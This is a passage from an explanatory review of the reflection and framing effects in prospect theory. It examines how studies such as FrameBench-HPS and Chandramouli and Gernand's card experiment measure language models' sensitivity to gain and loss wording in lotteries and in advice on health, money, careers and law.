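This curve is concave above present wealth and convex below it, so each further pound gained or lost changes utility by less than the one before. In the first 1979 problem, the sure gain has a utility of √3,000, about 54.8, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × √4,000, about 50.6, so the chooser takes the sure gain. With losses, the utilities become −54.8 for the sure loss and −50.6 for the gamble, so the chooser gambles.

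The theory allows a utility curve to bend differently above and below present wealth, so one utility function can produce both choices, and together they break neither axiom. Someone whose curve is concave everywhere would accept the sure loss of 3,000, which is just as consistent.

Laury and Holt give the general argument. If the value of every loss is −L times the value of the same-sized gain, and the chooser weights probabilities the same way for both, then changing all the signs multiplies the value of each option by −L. The better option among gains therefore becomes the worse one among losses, whatever the size of L. Prospect theory with its 1992 median parameters nearly meets these conditions, because the two curvature parameters are equal and the two weighting parameters differ only slightly.

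### When final wealth is the same

Another pair of problems in the 1979 paper does expose an inconsistency. Kahneman and Tversky told one group of people that they had received 1,000 in addition to whatever they owned, then asked them to choose between a sure gain of 500 and a 50% chance of gaining 1,000. They told a second group that they had received 2,000, then asked them to choose between a sure loss of 500 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000.

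Adding the bonus to the outcomes shows that both groups faced the same decision. The sure option leaves a person 1,500 richer, and the gamble leaves them 1,000 or 2,000 richer with equal probability. If W is the person's wealth beforehand and U is their utility for total wealth, the sure option is better in both problems when

U(W + 1,500) > ½ U(W + 1,000) + ½ U(W + 2,000).

This inequality is either true or false, so it can't justify both caution in one problem and risk in the other. But 84% of the first group took the sure gain, and 69% of the second group gambled when facing a loss.

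The inconsistency comes from letting the bonus reset the reference point, and the shape of the square-root curve isn't enough to cause it. If the bend in the curve stays at W, every outcome in both problems is a gain. The sure option has a utility of √1,500, about 38.7, against about 38.2 for the gamble, so the chooser takes the sure option both times. To get the 1979 pattern, the bend has to move with the bonus, to W + 1,000 in one problem and W + 2,000 in the other. In the first case, the chooser compares √500 with ½√1,000 and takes the sure option. In the second, the chooser compares −√500 with −½√1,000 and gambles.

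One could still defend the switch by arguing that losing 500 from a gift of 2,000 feels different from winning 500 on top of 1,000, so the outcomes differ. Expected utility theory allows this because it leaves open what counts as an outcome. But if an outcome can include the feeling of having lost, almost any switch can be defended in the same way. The defence is also harder to make for a model advising a client about money. The client ends up with the same amount either way, and the model would need some reason to think that this client cares whether it came through a gain or a loss.

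People don't always make this mistake when the money is real. In the experiment behind *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, each participant made 100 choices between lotteries, some with a stake followed by possible losses. Most participants seem to have added the stake to the loss and judged the net payment. However, Laury and Holt cite two experiments from 1989 and 1990 in which people with such a stake played safe in the gain version and gambled in the loss version. They also suggest that the larger stake itself, rather than the wording, may have made people more willing to take risks.

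### The item used for models

Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), in *STEER*, a benchmark of economic rationality for language models, illustrate the test with these two choices:

- a sure gain of $50, or a 50% chance of gaining $100;
- a sure loss of $50, or a 50% chance of losing $100.

Both options have an expected value of $50 in the first choice and −$50 in the second. A risk-neutral chooser is therefore indifferent both times and can pick any of the four combinations without contradicting itself. A model that calculates expected values will find a tie and has to break it somehow, perhaps by taking the first option listed. If the experimenter changes the order of the options between the two choices, such a model could appear to show the reflection effect when it has no preference.

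Raman and colleagues base their right answers on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and, where the axioms don't settle the matter, on risk neutrality. Neither standard identifies a right answer here, because the axioms allow all four combinations and a risk-neutral chooser would be indifferent in each choice. Marking a switch as an error requires a further rule that a chooser should have the same attitude to risk for losses as for gains. Their illustration also presents the second choice straight after the first, so a model that answers both together can make its answers match.

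Varying the sure amount lets an experimenter distinguish three kinds of chooser without relying on how a model breaks a tie. For the 50% chance of gaining $100, a chooser with the 1992 median parameters has a certainty equivalent of about $37. For the 50% chance of losing $100, the same chooser finds a sure loss of about $41 equally bad. This chooser therefore takes a sure $50 gain, which exceeds $37, and refuses a sure $50 loss, which is worse than losing $41. Someone who is risk averse throughout would also accept a sure gain of less than $50 instead of the gamble, but would accept a sure loss of more than $50 to avoid the gamble. A risk-neutral chooser would switch at $50 in both cases.

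Adding a stake also turns the item into a test of consistency. The model first reads that it, or the client it is advising, has received $100, and then faces the choice between losses. The sure option now leaves $50, and the gamble leaves $100 or nothing with equal probability, the same final amounts as in the choice between gains with no stake. A model with a settled preference about money should make the same choice in both cases, but it can choose differently between losses with no stake without being inconsistent.

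### Two ways to score a model

The rule that attitudes to risk must match can be turned into a score. Let g be the share of runs in which a model takes the safe option among gains, and l the share in which it takes the safe option among losses. A same-attitude score is then

1 − |g − l|.

In the same notation, the frame consistency score of Ge and colleagues for one pair of questions is

1 − |g − (1 − l)|.

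The only difference is that 1 − l, the share of gambles among losses, has replaced l.

| Chooser | Safe share, gains | Safe share, losses | Same-attitude score | Frame consistency of Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in gains, gambles in losses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always gambles | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gambles in gains, safe in losses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
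| People in 1979, first problem | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 in 2022, same problem | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

The first two rows are complete opposites, although expected utility theory allows both. The same GPT-3 answers to the 1979 problem look nearly perfect on the second score and mediocre on the first.

A model can do well on both scores only by being indecisive. If it gives the same answer in every run to at least one of the two questions, its two scores add up to exactly 1. A model that picks at random gets full marks on both, so these scores, like the framing gap, mean little without a measure of decisiveness.

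The formula of Ge and colleagues makes sense for a chooser who ranks options by expected value, because changing the signs reverses that ranking. Their loss questions include no stake to make up for the losses, so the final amounts differ from those in the gain questions. The appendix to their paper lists three pairs, shown here as gains:

- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96;
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for sure;
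- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4.

The two options in each pair have different expected values (33 against 32.64, 4,000 against 3,500, and 0.70 against 0.80), whereas the options in the $50 item have the same expected value.

A risk-neutral chooser and one with the 1992 median parameters both switch in all three pairs and get a perfect score of 1, but they disagree on four of the six questions. They agree only on the first pair. In the second, the chooser with the median parameters takes the sure gain of 3,500 but gambles when the options are losses. In the third, it takes the 10% chance of gaining 7 and the 20% chance of losing 4. The risk-neutral chooser makes the opposite choice each time.

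Ge and colleagues were surprised that their human participants were less sensitive to "gain/loss framing" than the conversational models were. But the human score isn't evidence that people resist framing, because a group of people who show the reflection effect will score well on this measure, and a group that splits evenly on a loss question can't score below 0.5 on that pair. Reporting g and l separately for each pair avoids this problem, because readers can see which way a model switched and calculate either score themselves.

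## The framing effect in choices between a sure outcome and a gamble

Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known test of the framing effect, the disease problem, in 1981. The United States is preparing for an unusual disease, which experts expect to kill 600 people, and must choose between two programmes. One group of people read the options in gain wording:

- 200 people will be saved;
- a 1/3 probability that all 600 will be saved, and a 2/3 probability that nobody will.

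Another group read them in loss wording:

- 400 people will die;
- a 1/3 probability that nobody will die, and a 2/3 probability that all 600 will.

If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so the two sure options are the same, and so are the two gambles. Yet 72% of people chose the sure option when the outcomes were worded as gains, and only 22% chose it when they were worded as losses, a framing gap of 50 points.

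Prospect theory explains the switch by a change in reference point. The word "saved" suggests a starting point of 600 deaths, so survivors count as gains, while "die" suggests a starting point of no deaths, so deaths count as losses. With the 1992 median parameters, which come from choices about money, the gamble is worth about 88% as much as the sure option in the gain wording. In the loss wording, it feels about 81% as bad as 400 certain deaths. The same person would therefore choose the sure option in the gain wording and the gamble in the loss wording.

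Each programme saves 200 people on average, so a model that calculates expected values finds the two equal, as it does with the $50 item in the reflection test. Such a model can still show a framing gap because equal expected values don't favour either programme.

### Types of framing and the size of the human effect

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth sorted framing studies into three types in 1998. Risky-choice framing, as in the disease problem, describes a sure outcome and a gamble as gains or as losses. Attribute framing describes one feature of something favourably or unfavourably, for example calling minced beef "75% lean" or "25% fat", and people then judge it. Goal framing stresses either the benefits of doing something or the harms of not doing it, as a leaflet about cancer screening might, and researchers measure how well the message persuades. Only risky-choice framing involves a gamble,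 so tests of the other two don't measure a model's attitude to risk.

The original 50-point gap is a poor benchmark for people in general. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) gave 1,697 American adults problems about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Those who saw the standard wordings chose the gamble 24% of the time with gain wording and 48% of the time with loss wording, a gap of 24 points. They still chose the sure outcome slightly more often than the gamble with loss wording, so the overall preference did not reverse.

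### What a test of a model needs

In an early test, *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard each chose one programme for a hypothetical disease in gain wording and the other in loss wording. When the researchers retested Bard in August 2023, it chose the same programme both times. A single pair of wordings about a famous problem can't show whether a model is reacting to gains and losses, to some other feature of the sentences, or to a text it met in training. A sound test needs the following:

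- Every topic appears in both wordings. If the disease is always about lives saved and the storm always about equipment lost, a difference between topics will look like a framing gap.
- The order of the options is random.
- Each wording has paraphrases with the same numbers, which show how far the result depends on particular sentences.
- The model answers each question many times, in separate conversations.
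- Some of the scenarios are unfamiliar.

*Machine Psychology* (2023) criticises studies that copy published tasks word for word, because a model may reproduce text from its training data. One remedy is to run each textbook task alongside a version with the same structure but invented content, as *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) does.

### Six models and seven information cards

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) meets most of these requirements. Its four scenarios each put 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of municipal equipment in a storm, and hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saves a third of the units for certain, and the gamble saves all or none. In the outbreak and the storm, the gamble has a 1-in-3 chance of success. In the other two,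 the chance is unknown but plausibly between 10% and 50%.

The outbreak and the fund originally had gain wording, and the storm and the wildfire had loss wording. Chandramouli and Gernand added a mirrored version of each, so every topic appeared with both wordings. They also added two paraphrases of each original.

Chandramouli and Gernand tested whether the wording matters less when a model can read more about the options. Seven cards covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, worst case, side effects and who is affected, and each card had one line on each option. The model could open no cards, or up to two, three or four. It named the cards it wanted, read them, and answered with a single letter. They ran six models 30 times on each combination of conditions in November 2026, at a temperature of 1, and analysed 11,519 choices. The table shows their main comparison, which leaves out the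 paraphrases and has about 120 runs per wording at each card limit.

| Model | Safe share with no cards (gain / loss wording) | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards | Safe share with 4 cards (gain / loss wording) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 100% / 96% |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 100% / 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 100% / 90% |
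| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 | 98% / 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 | 99% / 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 | 100% / 34% |

Without cards, every model had a larger gap than DeKay's participants, though Gemini's was only slightly larger. When the wording changed, four of the six models switched their majority choice from the safe option to the gamble. The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the safe option more often than not under both wordings.

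With cards, the gap was smaller in 17 of 18 cases. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided in advance to treat a gap as practically negligible only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two cards met that standard.

The cards may have narrowed the gap without making the models any less sensitive to wording. Most of the details on them are drawbacks of the gamble: it takes effect later, has extra side effects, and harms more people or land if it fails. Models opened the worst-case and reliability cards most often, and both repeat the gamble's risks. A model that favors the gamble under loss wording therefore reads mostly reasons against it. Under gain wording, the model already favors the sure outcome, so the cards can hardly change its choices, and the gap narrows mainly because its choices under loss wording shift. The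 prompt also changed from a single question with no cards to a two-step exchange with two cards, which could have altered the answers too.

Neither explanation accounts for GPT-4o-mini's results. When the number of cards rose from two to four, the format stayed the same and the model was given more arguments for the safe option, but its share of safe choices under loss wording fell from 60% to 34%.

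### How far the result depends on the sentences

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from one scenario, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". In that scenario, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 66 of 90 runs and GPT-4o in 59 of 90. In every other scenario, both models chose the safe option at least 96% of the time. If the study had used only the original four scenarios, without the mirrored versions, these two models would have shown gaps of 0 to 2 points with cards and seemed unaffected by framing.

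Paraphrasing also changed the framing gap. Without cards, the gap differed between the original wording and the two paraphrases by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. With cards, it differed by 12 points or less for four of the models, up to 20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 35 to 48 for GPT-4o-mini. A framing gap measured with one wording is therefore at best a rough estimate of the gap with another, even when the numbers and the frame are the same.

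The study also included 198 students at Penn State University, who saw the four original scenarios and could open up to four cards in each. After opening no cards or one, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in gain wording and 49% in loss wording. After opening all four, they chose it 67% and 61% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. This looks like the narrowing in the models, but the design can't establish that the cards caused it, because the students always saw the two gain scenarios first, each topic came in only one wording, and the students chose how many cards to read. They opened fewer in the later scenarios, perhaps because they were tired.

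All six models answered without a reasoning step. Chandramouli and Gernand switched it off in Gemini 2.5 Flash and included no reasoning models, saying that Ge and colleagues had already found such models largely insensitive to gain-loss framing. But Ge and colleagues tested the reflection effect, so their result can't show that reasoning models ignore a change of wording.

### Jev and the memorised problem

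Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, returns a choice from a fixed list with a probability for each option, and writes no text. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev 1.13.0 in early October 2026 on an original framing task and an edited one, with 250 responses for each combination of task, wording and option order.

Jev's choices barely changed with the wording. In the original task, it chose the sure option every time in the gain wording and 97% of the time in the loss wording. It chose the gamble only 15 times, each time when the gamble was listed first. In the edited task, it chose the sure option in all 1,000 responses.

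The probabilities moved much more. In the original task, loss wording raised the average probability on the gamble by 34 points. Jev's reported confidence is twice the probability of its preferred option, minus one, so the average confidence scores imply that the gamble's probability rose from about 5% to just under 40%. That is still below the 50% at which the choice would flip. In the edited task, loss wording instead lowered the gamble's probability by about 11 points, from roughly 31% to 21%.

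A test that recorded only choices would have missed both shifts. The shifts would matter for software that acts on a choice only when its probability passes a threshold, such as 80%.

The change of direction suggests that the human-like shift depended on something specific to the original text. Jev may have learned from published accounts that people gamble when the problem mentions deaths, and reproduced that pattern only when the problem matched those accounts. The same study found a starker contrast on a famous probability question, where Jev answered the original correctly in all 500 responses and an edited version wrongly in all 500. Imperatrice and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove memorisation. There was only one edited framing task, and its other changes could have reversed the effect.

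Memorisation explains less of what Chandramouli and Gernand found. The outbreak scenario is nearly the same as the disease problem, so GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could have still gambled there because they recognised it, or because it mentions deaths. But GPT-4o-mini's biggest gap with cards was on the reserve fund, a story that no famous experiment uses. It chose the safe option in all 90 runs when that option preserved $200,000, and in 19 of 90 when it lost $400,000. Like the other three scenarios, the reserve fund keeps the number 600 and the one-third split, so a model might still recognise the template. Testing with new numbers would therefore be as useful as testing with new stories.

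A model can make the same choice under both wordings of the disease problem because it saw the problem in training, or make different choices because it learned how people usually answer. Results on the original text are therefore weak evidence of how wording affects a model's choices in general.

### Military, civilian and mathematical versions

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave newly written scenarios to GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking, and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each scenario offered three options with the same expected value: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two. The points stood for things like market share or territory. Each model answered each version 25 times. The table pools the five models' answers.

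| Scenario | Safe share, gain version | Safe share, loss version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business merger | 62% | 66% | −3 |
| Career change | 42% | 87% | −46 |
| Championship game | 89% | 8% | 81 |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% | 30 |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% | 42 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Trade route crisis | 82% | 88% | −6 |

Payne's data don't support the claim in his abstract that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. The championship game, a civilian scenario, has nearly twice the gap of the border dispute, and the career change has a larger gap than any military scenario, though in the opposite direction. The two military confrontations do stand out for their consistency in English, with all five models taking more risk in the loss version of both.

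A more basic problem is that the two versions of a scenario often describe different situations. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left. In the loss version, the team trails by 15 points. Avoiding a further half-point loss is useless to a team that far behind, and GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for choosing the all-out attack. A coach who plays safe when level and attacks when far behind is responding to the score. The loss version of the career scenario adds widespread layoffs, which have the opposite effect of making the safe option, a guaranteed job, more valuable. The differences in choices between versions therefore show that models respond to circumstances, and they aren't evidence against description invariance.

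The two military versions come closer to differing only in wording. In both, State B has occupied the disputed territory. The loss version describes this as a threat to sovereignty, and the gain version describes it as an opportunity to strengthen control. However, only the loss version includes a warning of permanent loss if nobody acts.

Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same three options in mathematical notation, with a starting point either at or below a reference level. When the models could declare a tie, o3 did so in all 200 runs and GPT-4o in 196. When they had to choose, both chose the sure option in every valid answer, whatever the starting point. Payne concludes that the framing effect is embedded in language and that the models are rational without it.

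The prompt guarantees the first of these results. It defines the value of a change Δ as V(Δ) = Δ, and the instruction is to choose the action with the highest expected value. In prospect theory's terms, this sets the value function's parameters to 1 and means the model has to use the probabilities as stated. Any model that follows the instructions must find a tie, so the experiment shows that the two models can do the arithmetic, but not what they would prefer if the prompt didn't specify the value function.

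When forced to choose between options of equal expected value without a story, both models picked the sure outcome every time. If they had broken ties the same way in the scenarios, they would have picked it in both versions. They didn't, so the stories made them more willing to gamble, and calculating expected values didn't prevent this. Payne also found little relation between how often models calculated expected values and the size of their framing gaps, and no consistent difference between the reasoning models and the others. The calculation couldn't have settled the choice, because every option in a scenario had the same expected value.

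### Do the two wordings mean the same thing?

The tests treat a switch as an error because the two descriptions are equivalent. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie object that a speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions can carry information. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full a moment ago, so a listener who hears "half empty" has some evidence that the glass was recently full. Likewise, an official who says that a programme will save 200 people may be hinting that it is a good one. A listener who switches because of that hint is using evidence and is not necessarily inconsistent.

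*Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) raises a more specific objection, that readers may not take the numbers in the disease problem as exact. In the gain wording, the sure option gives the outcome for 200 people and leaves out the other 400. Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the sure option is better than the gamble in the gain wording and worse in the loss wording, so it is correct to choose the sure option in the first case and the gamble in the second.

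Mandel asked people how they had read the numbers in a similar problem about a war zone, and 64% answered "at least" while 30% answered "exactly". Only those who answered "at least" showed a framing effect. When he completed both descriptions ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), the share answering "at least" fell to 24% and the wording no longer affected choices.

DeKay's larger sample supports part of this. When both options were fully described, the gap shrank from 24 points to 10, so incomplete descriptions seem to account for more than half of the human effect. DeKay notes, however, that people might simply prefer options that mention only good outcomes, which would narrow the gap in the same way even if no one read "200" as a minimum. The remaining 10 points are harder to justify, because the full descriptions state what happens to everyone at risk.

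The objection also applies to the no-card results of Chandramouli and Gernand, whose safe options leave out the rest of the 600. A few of their paraphrases use "exactly 200" or "exactly 400", but no topic has "exactly" in both wordings, so these paraphrases don't settle whether the objection is right.

The cards provide a rough test of the "at least" reading. In gain wording, the worst-case card supplies the missing loss of 400, and in loss wording, the benefits card supplies the missing 200 kept. At the four-card limit, GPT-4o-mini opened the worst-case card in 95% of its runs and the benefits card in 86%, so at most 19% of its runs can have left the safe option incomplete. Over all versions, including paraphrases, its gap was 58 points. Even if the choice in every incomplete run widened the gap, those runs could explain at most 38 of the 58 points. The "at least" reading therefore can't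 explain GPT-4o-mini's whole gap. Llama 4 Maverick's gap was about half as large, and the same calculation can't rule out that the reading explains all of it.

With two cards, GPT-4.1 opened the benefits card in only 12% of runs, and therefore rarely read in the loss wording that 200 would be kept. Its gap still fell from 62 points to 11, so completing the description can't have been the main cause. The arguments against the gamble are a more likely cause, though the reliability card's statement that the safe outcome is certain may also have made the numbers seem exact.

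Incomplete descriptions also complicate the broadest study of wording, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). The study gave 82 models two versions of a voting game in which people who choose B die unless enough others choose it too. The models chose B in 4% of runs under one wording and 69% under the other. However, the first version states that anyone who chooses A will survive, while the second leaves the reader to work this out, which may explain some of the shift. The versions also don't contrast gains with losses, and each had only one text. The study still shows that sensitivity to wording is widespread among models.

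Sher and McKenzie's objection is harder to test, because a model has no way to detect that an experimenter chose the wording deliberately. In ordinary use, a client who asks how to avoid losing $400,000 may be revealing a fear of loss that an adviser should consider. But such a hint should matter less as the facts become more complete, and GPT-4o-mini's gap was no smaller with four cards than with none. An account based on hints would also have to explain why loss wording moved Jev towards the gamble in one text and away from it in another. Framing has practical consequences beyond gambles. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that switching between gain and loss wording changed the type of recommendation in about a third of matched sets of questions.

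Both objections assume that a model draws the same inferences as a human listener, which there is some reason to doubt. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) found that models are worse than people at interpreting exaggerated and round prices, although it didn't test the "at least" reading. None of the three framing studies asked a model what it took "200" to mean. A researcher could ask the model Mandel's question right after it chooses, or state both the 200 and the 400 in each wording and compare the remaining gap with the 10-point gap DeKay found in people.

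## Framing in advice about health, money, careers and law

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually describe one option, such as starting a treatment or signing a settlement, and say how likely it is to work. They rarely present two lotteries to compare, and they often don't mention the alternative of doing nothing. Gain wording then gives the chance of success ("60% chance of success"), and loss wording gives the chance of failure ("40% chance of not succeeding").

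If p is the probability of success, expected utility theory recommends the action when

p × U(success) + (1 − p) × U(failure) > U(not acting).

Both wordings give the same p, so they must lead to the same recommendation. The right recommendation depends on the three utilities, which a short question seldom reveals. A framing test can therefore show that a model's advice is inconsistent without showing which answer was wrong.

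Loss wording also tends to shift advice in the opposite direction from the disease problem, where it applied to both options and made the gamble more attractive. When a question describes only one action, mentioning failure makes only that action look worse. This is closer to attribute framing (the "25% fat" label) than to risky-choice framing. A model whose advice changes this way still violates description invariance, but it isn't showing the risk seeking over losses that prospect theory describes.

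### Survival and mortality figures

In an early medical test, Wang and Redelmeier (*Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) gave GPT-4 and Gemini-1.0-Pro clinical cases designed to trigger ten biases. In a case about lung cancer, GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75% of its answers when given survival statistics and in 12% when given mortality statistics.

In *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025), the models answered in the roles of 500 clinicians with different specialties, experience and locations. GPT-4 showed a gap of 63 points between framings, compared with 34 points for physicians on a similar case in earlier research. Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no framing effect on the same case as GPT-4.

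Because GPT-4 is one model and the 500 roles made little difference to its biases, its answers can't be treated as those of 500 separate advisers. The framing result also rests on a single case, similar to one that researchers had already given to physicians, so it may have been in GPT-4's training data. Weak arithmetic is unlikely to explain the framing result, because GPT-4 correctly adjusted for false positives more than 90% of the time on a question about a positive screening test that people often get wrong.

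### FrameBench-HPS

In October 2026, *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, by Yuyao Zhang and colleagues, introduced a much broader test, FrameBench-HPS. Its 240 scenarios are divided equally among four areas: healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. GPT-5 drafted 288 candidates, and the researchers selected and refined the final set. Each scenario is presented with four probabilities of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and in three wordings, which makes 2,880 prompts.

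In one scenario, a person asks whether to invest $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain wording gives "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the loss wording gives "a 40% chance that it will not". The neutral wording gives the estimated probability of a positive outcome. Like the gain wording, it mentions only success, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a secondary comparison. Two annotators checked that the wordings of each scenario differed only in framing.

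Seven models answered every prompt separately with "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and a brief explanation. They also rated the risk of the action, their confidence, and how strongly the answer supported a concrete course of action, each from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues then compared the recommendations under gain and loss wording:

- A category change is any difference between the two recommendations.
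- A direct reversal is a category change between "yes" and "no", in either direction.

The analysis covered 6,644 complete groups, each consisting of one model's valid answers to all three wordings of a scenario at one probability. The answer category differed between wordings in 2,153 groups (32.4%), but only 42 groups (0.63%) showed a direct reversal. "Uncertain" was one of the two answers in 98.1% of the changes.

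| Answer under gain wording | Answer under loss wording | Groups | Share of all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 | 19.6% |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 | 10.2% |
| Uncertain, or no | Yes, or uncertain (respectively) | 129 | 1.9% |
| Yes or no | The opposite | 42 | 0.6% |

Loss wording moved the advice towards "no" in at least 92% of the changes. Random variation would have moved it in both directions about equally often.

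| Model | Category change | Direct reversal | Average rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini changed category far more often than the other models, and without it the average rate falls to about 27%. It also had the largest framing gap in Chandramouli and Gernand's lotteries with three or four information cards. Loss wording made it gamble more in those lotteries, but here loss wording made it rate the same action as riskier. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before answering, yet both changed category more often than GPT-4.1-mini, which answers directly, so reasoning first evidently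 doesn't prevent wording from affecting a model's advice.

The wording mattered most when success was unlikely. On average, loss wording raised the risk rating by 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success, 0.29 at 40%, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%. A possible explanation is that, when the chance of success is 20%, the loss wording mentions an 80% chance of failure, while the gain wording mentions only the 20% chance of success. The confidence ratings fit this explanation. At a 20% chance of success, the models rated themselves 0.79 points more confident under loss wording, but at 80% they rated themselves 0.14 points less confident.

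Zhang and colleagues also checked whether people would notice a difference in the answers. Three annotators with backgrounds in computer science rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model or wording had produced them. The average rating for how risky the answer made the action sound rose from 3.24 under gain wording to 3.51 under loss wording. The rating for directiveness, or how directly the answer guided the user towards a concrete action, rose from 3.23 to 3.55. Ratings of how certain the answer sounded hardly changed. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another, and their directiveness ratings correlated weakly with the models' own scores for supporting a concrete action. The models' self-ratings are therefore a poor guide to how their advice reads, except on risk, where their correlation with the human ratings was about 0.7.

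### Legal and financial advice

FrameBench-HPS gives the most direct evidence on framing in legal and financial advice, although Zhang and colleagues break their results down by model and probability rather than by domain. In people, legal training may reduce susceptibility to framing. *Lawyer and Nonlawyer Susceptibility to Framing Effects in Out-of-Court Civil Litigation Settlement* (2014) found some evidence that framing affected lawyers less than nonlawyers when they decided whether to settle. The lawyers were also more likely to consider the case's expected financial value.

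*The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, a larger study by Rizner, tested legal advice from models by changing a contract term instead of the wording of a probability. It covers 158,388 answers from five models about whether to break a contract for a better offer. When a clause fixed the damages in advance, the models recommended breaking the contract more often, by an average of 8.9 percentage points. The clause is part of the deal, so responding to it may be legitimate. The choice of model mattered far more than the clause. On the same facts, without the instruction to act as the client's attorney, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

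### Separating framing from chance

Some category changes would have happened by chance, even without rewording. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and ran each prompt three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recommendations differed in 7.1% of pairs when both answers came from the same wording and in 34.3% when the wordings differed, a 27-point difference that chance can't explain.

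The conversational style made little difference overall. Zhang and colleagues paired each run under gain wording with the run of the same number under loss wording. The category changed in 34.2% of pairs with the conversational prompts, compared with 36.8% with the original templates.

The figures for individual models are less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed category in 32.6% of groups on the full benchmark but in only 14.1% of the conversational pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 22.8% to 32.0%. The conversational test used fewer scenarios and new phrasing, and either could explain these shifts. Small differences in the benchmark table are therefore weak evidence of which model is safer to ask. GPT-5 wasn't in the repeat test, so an unknown part of its 33.4% may come from chance.

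A disagreement rate can be misleading without this kind of baseline, as a medical study shows. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, positive and negative versions of patients' questions, such as whether a treatment works or doesn't work for a condition. Both versions came with the same summaries of clinical trials. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each answer by the direction of the evidence it reported. Answers to the two versions disagreed in 28% of pairs, close to the FrameBench-HPS result. But two answers to the same positive question agreed only 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% across the two versions, so the wording accounts for only about four percentage points of the disagreement.

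In four-turn conversations, where the simulated patient kept pressing the same view, the difference grew to almost eight points. The effect may be smaller than in FrameBench-HPS because the models had evidence to consult, or because they had to report what the evidence shows instead of recommending an action. The rewording also differed from that in FrameBench-HPS, since it changed the question but not the probabilities.

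*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) also covers medicine, law and finance, but its rewordings build a suggested answer into the question, so it tests how models respond to leading questions.

### How serious is a move from "uncertain" to "no"?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the advice is not stable, even though only 0.63% of groups reversed, because a model can still go from withholding a recommendation to advising against the action. How much this shift matters depends on what the person does after hearing "uncertain".

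For someone who acts only on a clear "yes", the changes that matter are those between "yes" and either of the other answers. From the counts above, these make up between 10.9% and 12.8% of all groups. For someone who goes ahead unless the answer is "no", perhaps because a doctor has already recommended the treatment, the changes that matter are those between "no" and either of the other answers, which make up between 20.2% and 22.2%. If people followed the advice in these ways, the wording would change what they did at a rate far above the reversal rate but below 32.4%, though some of those changes would still be due to chance.

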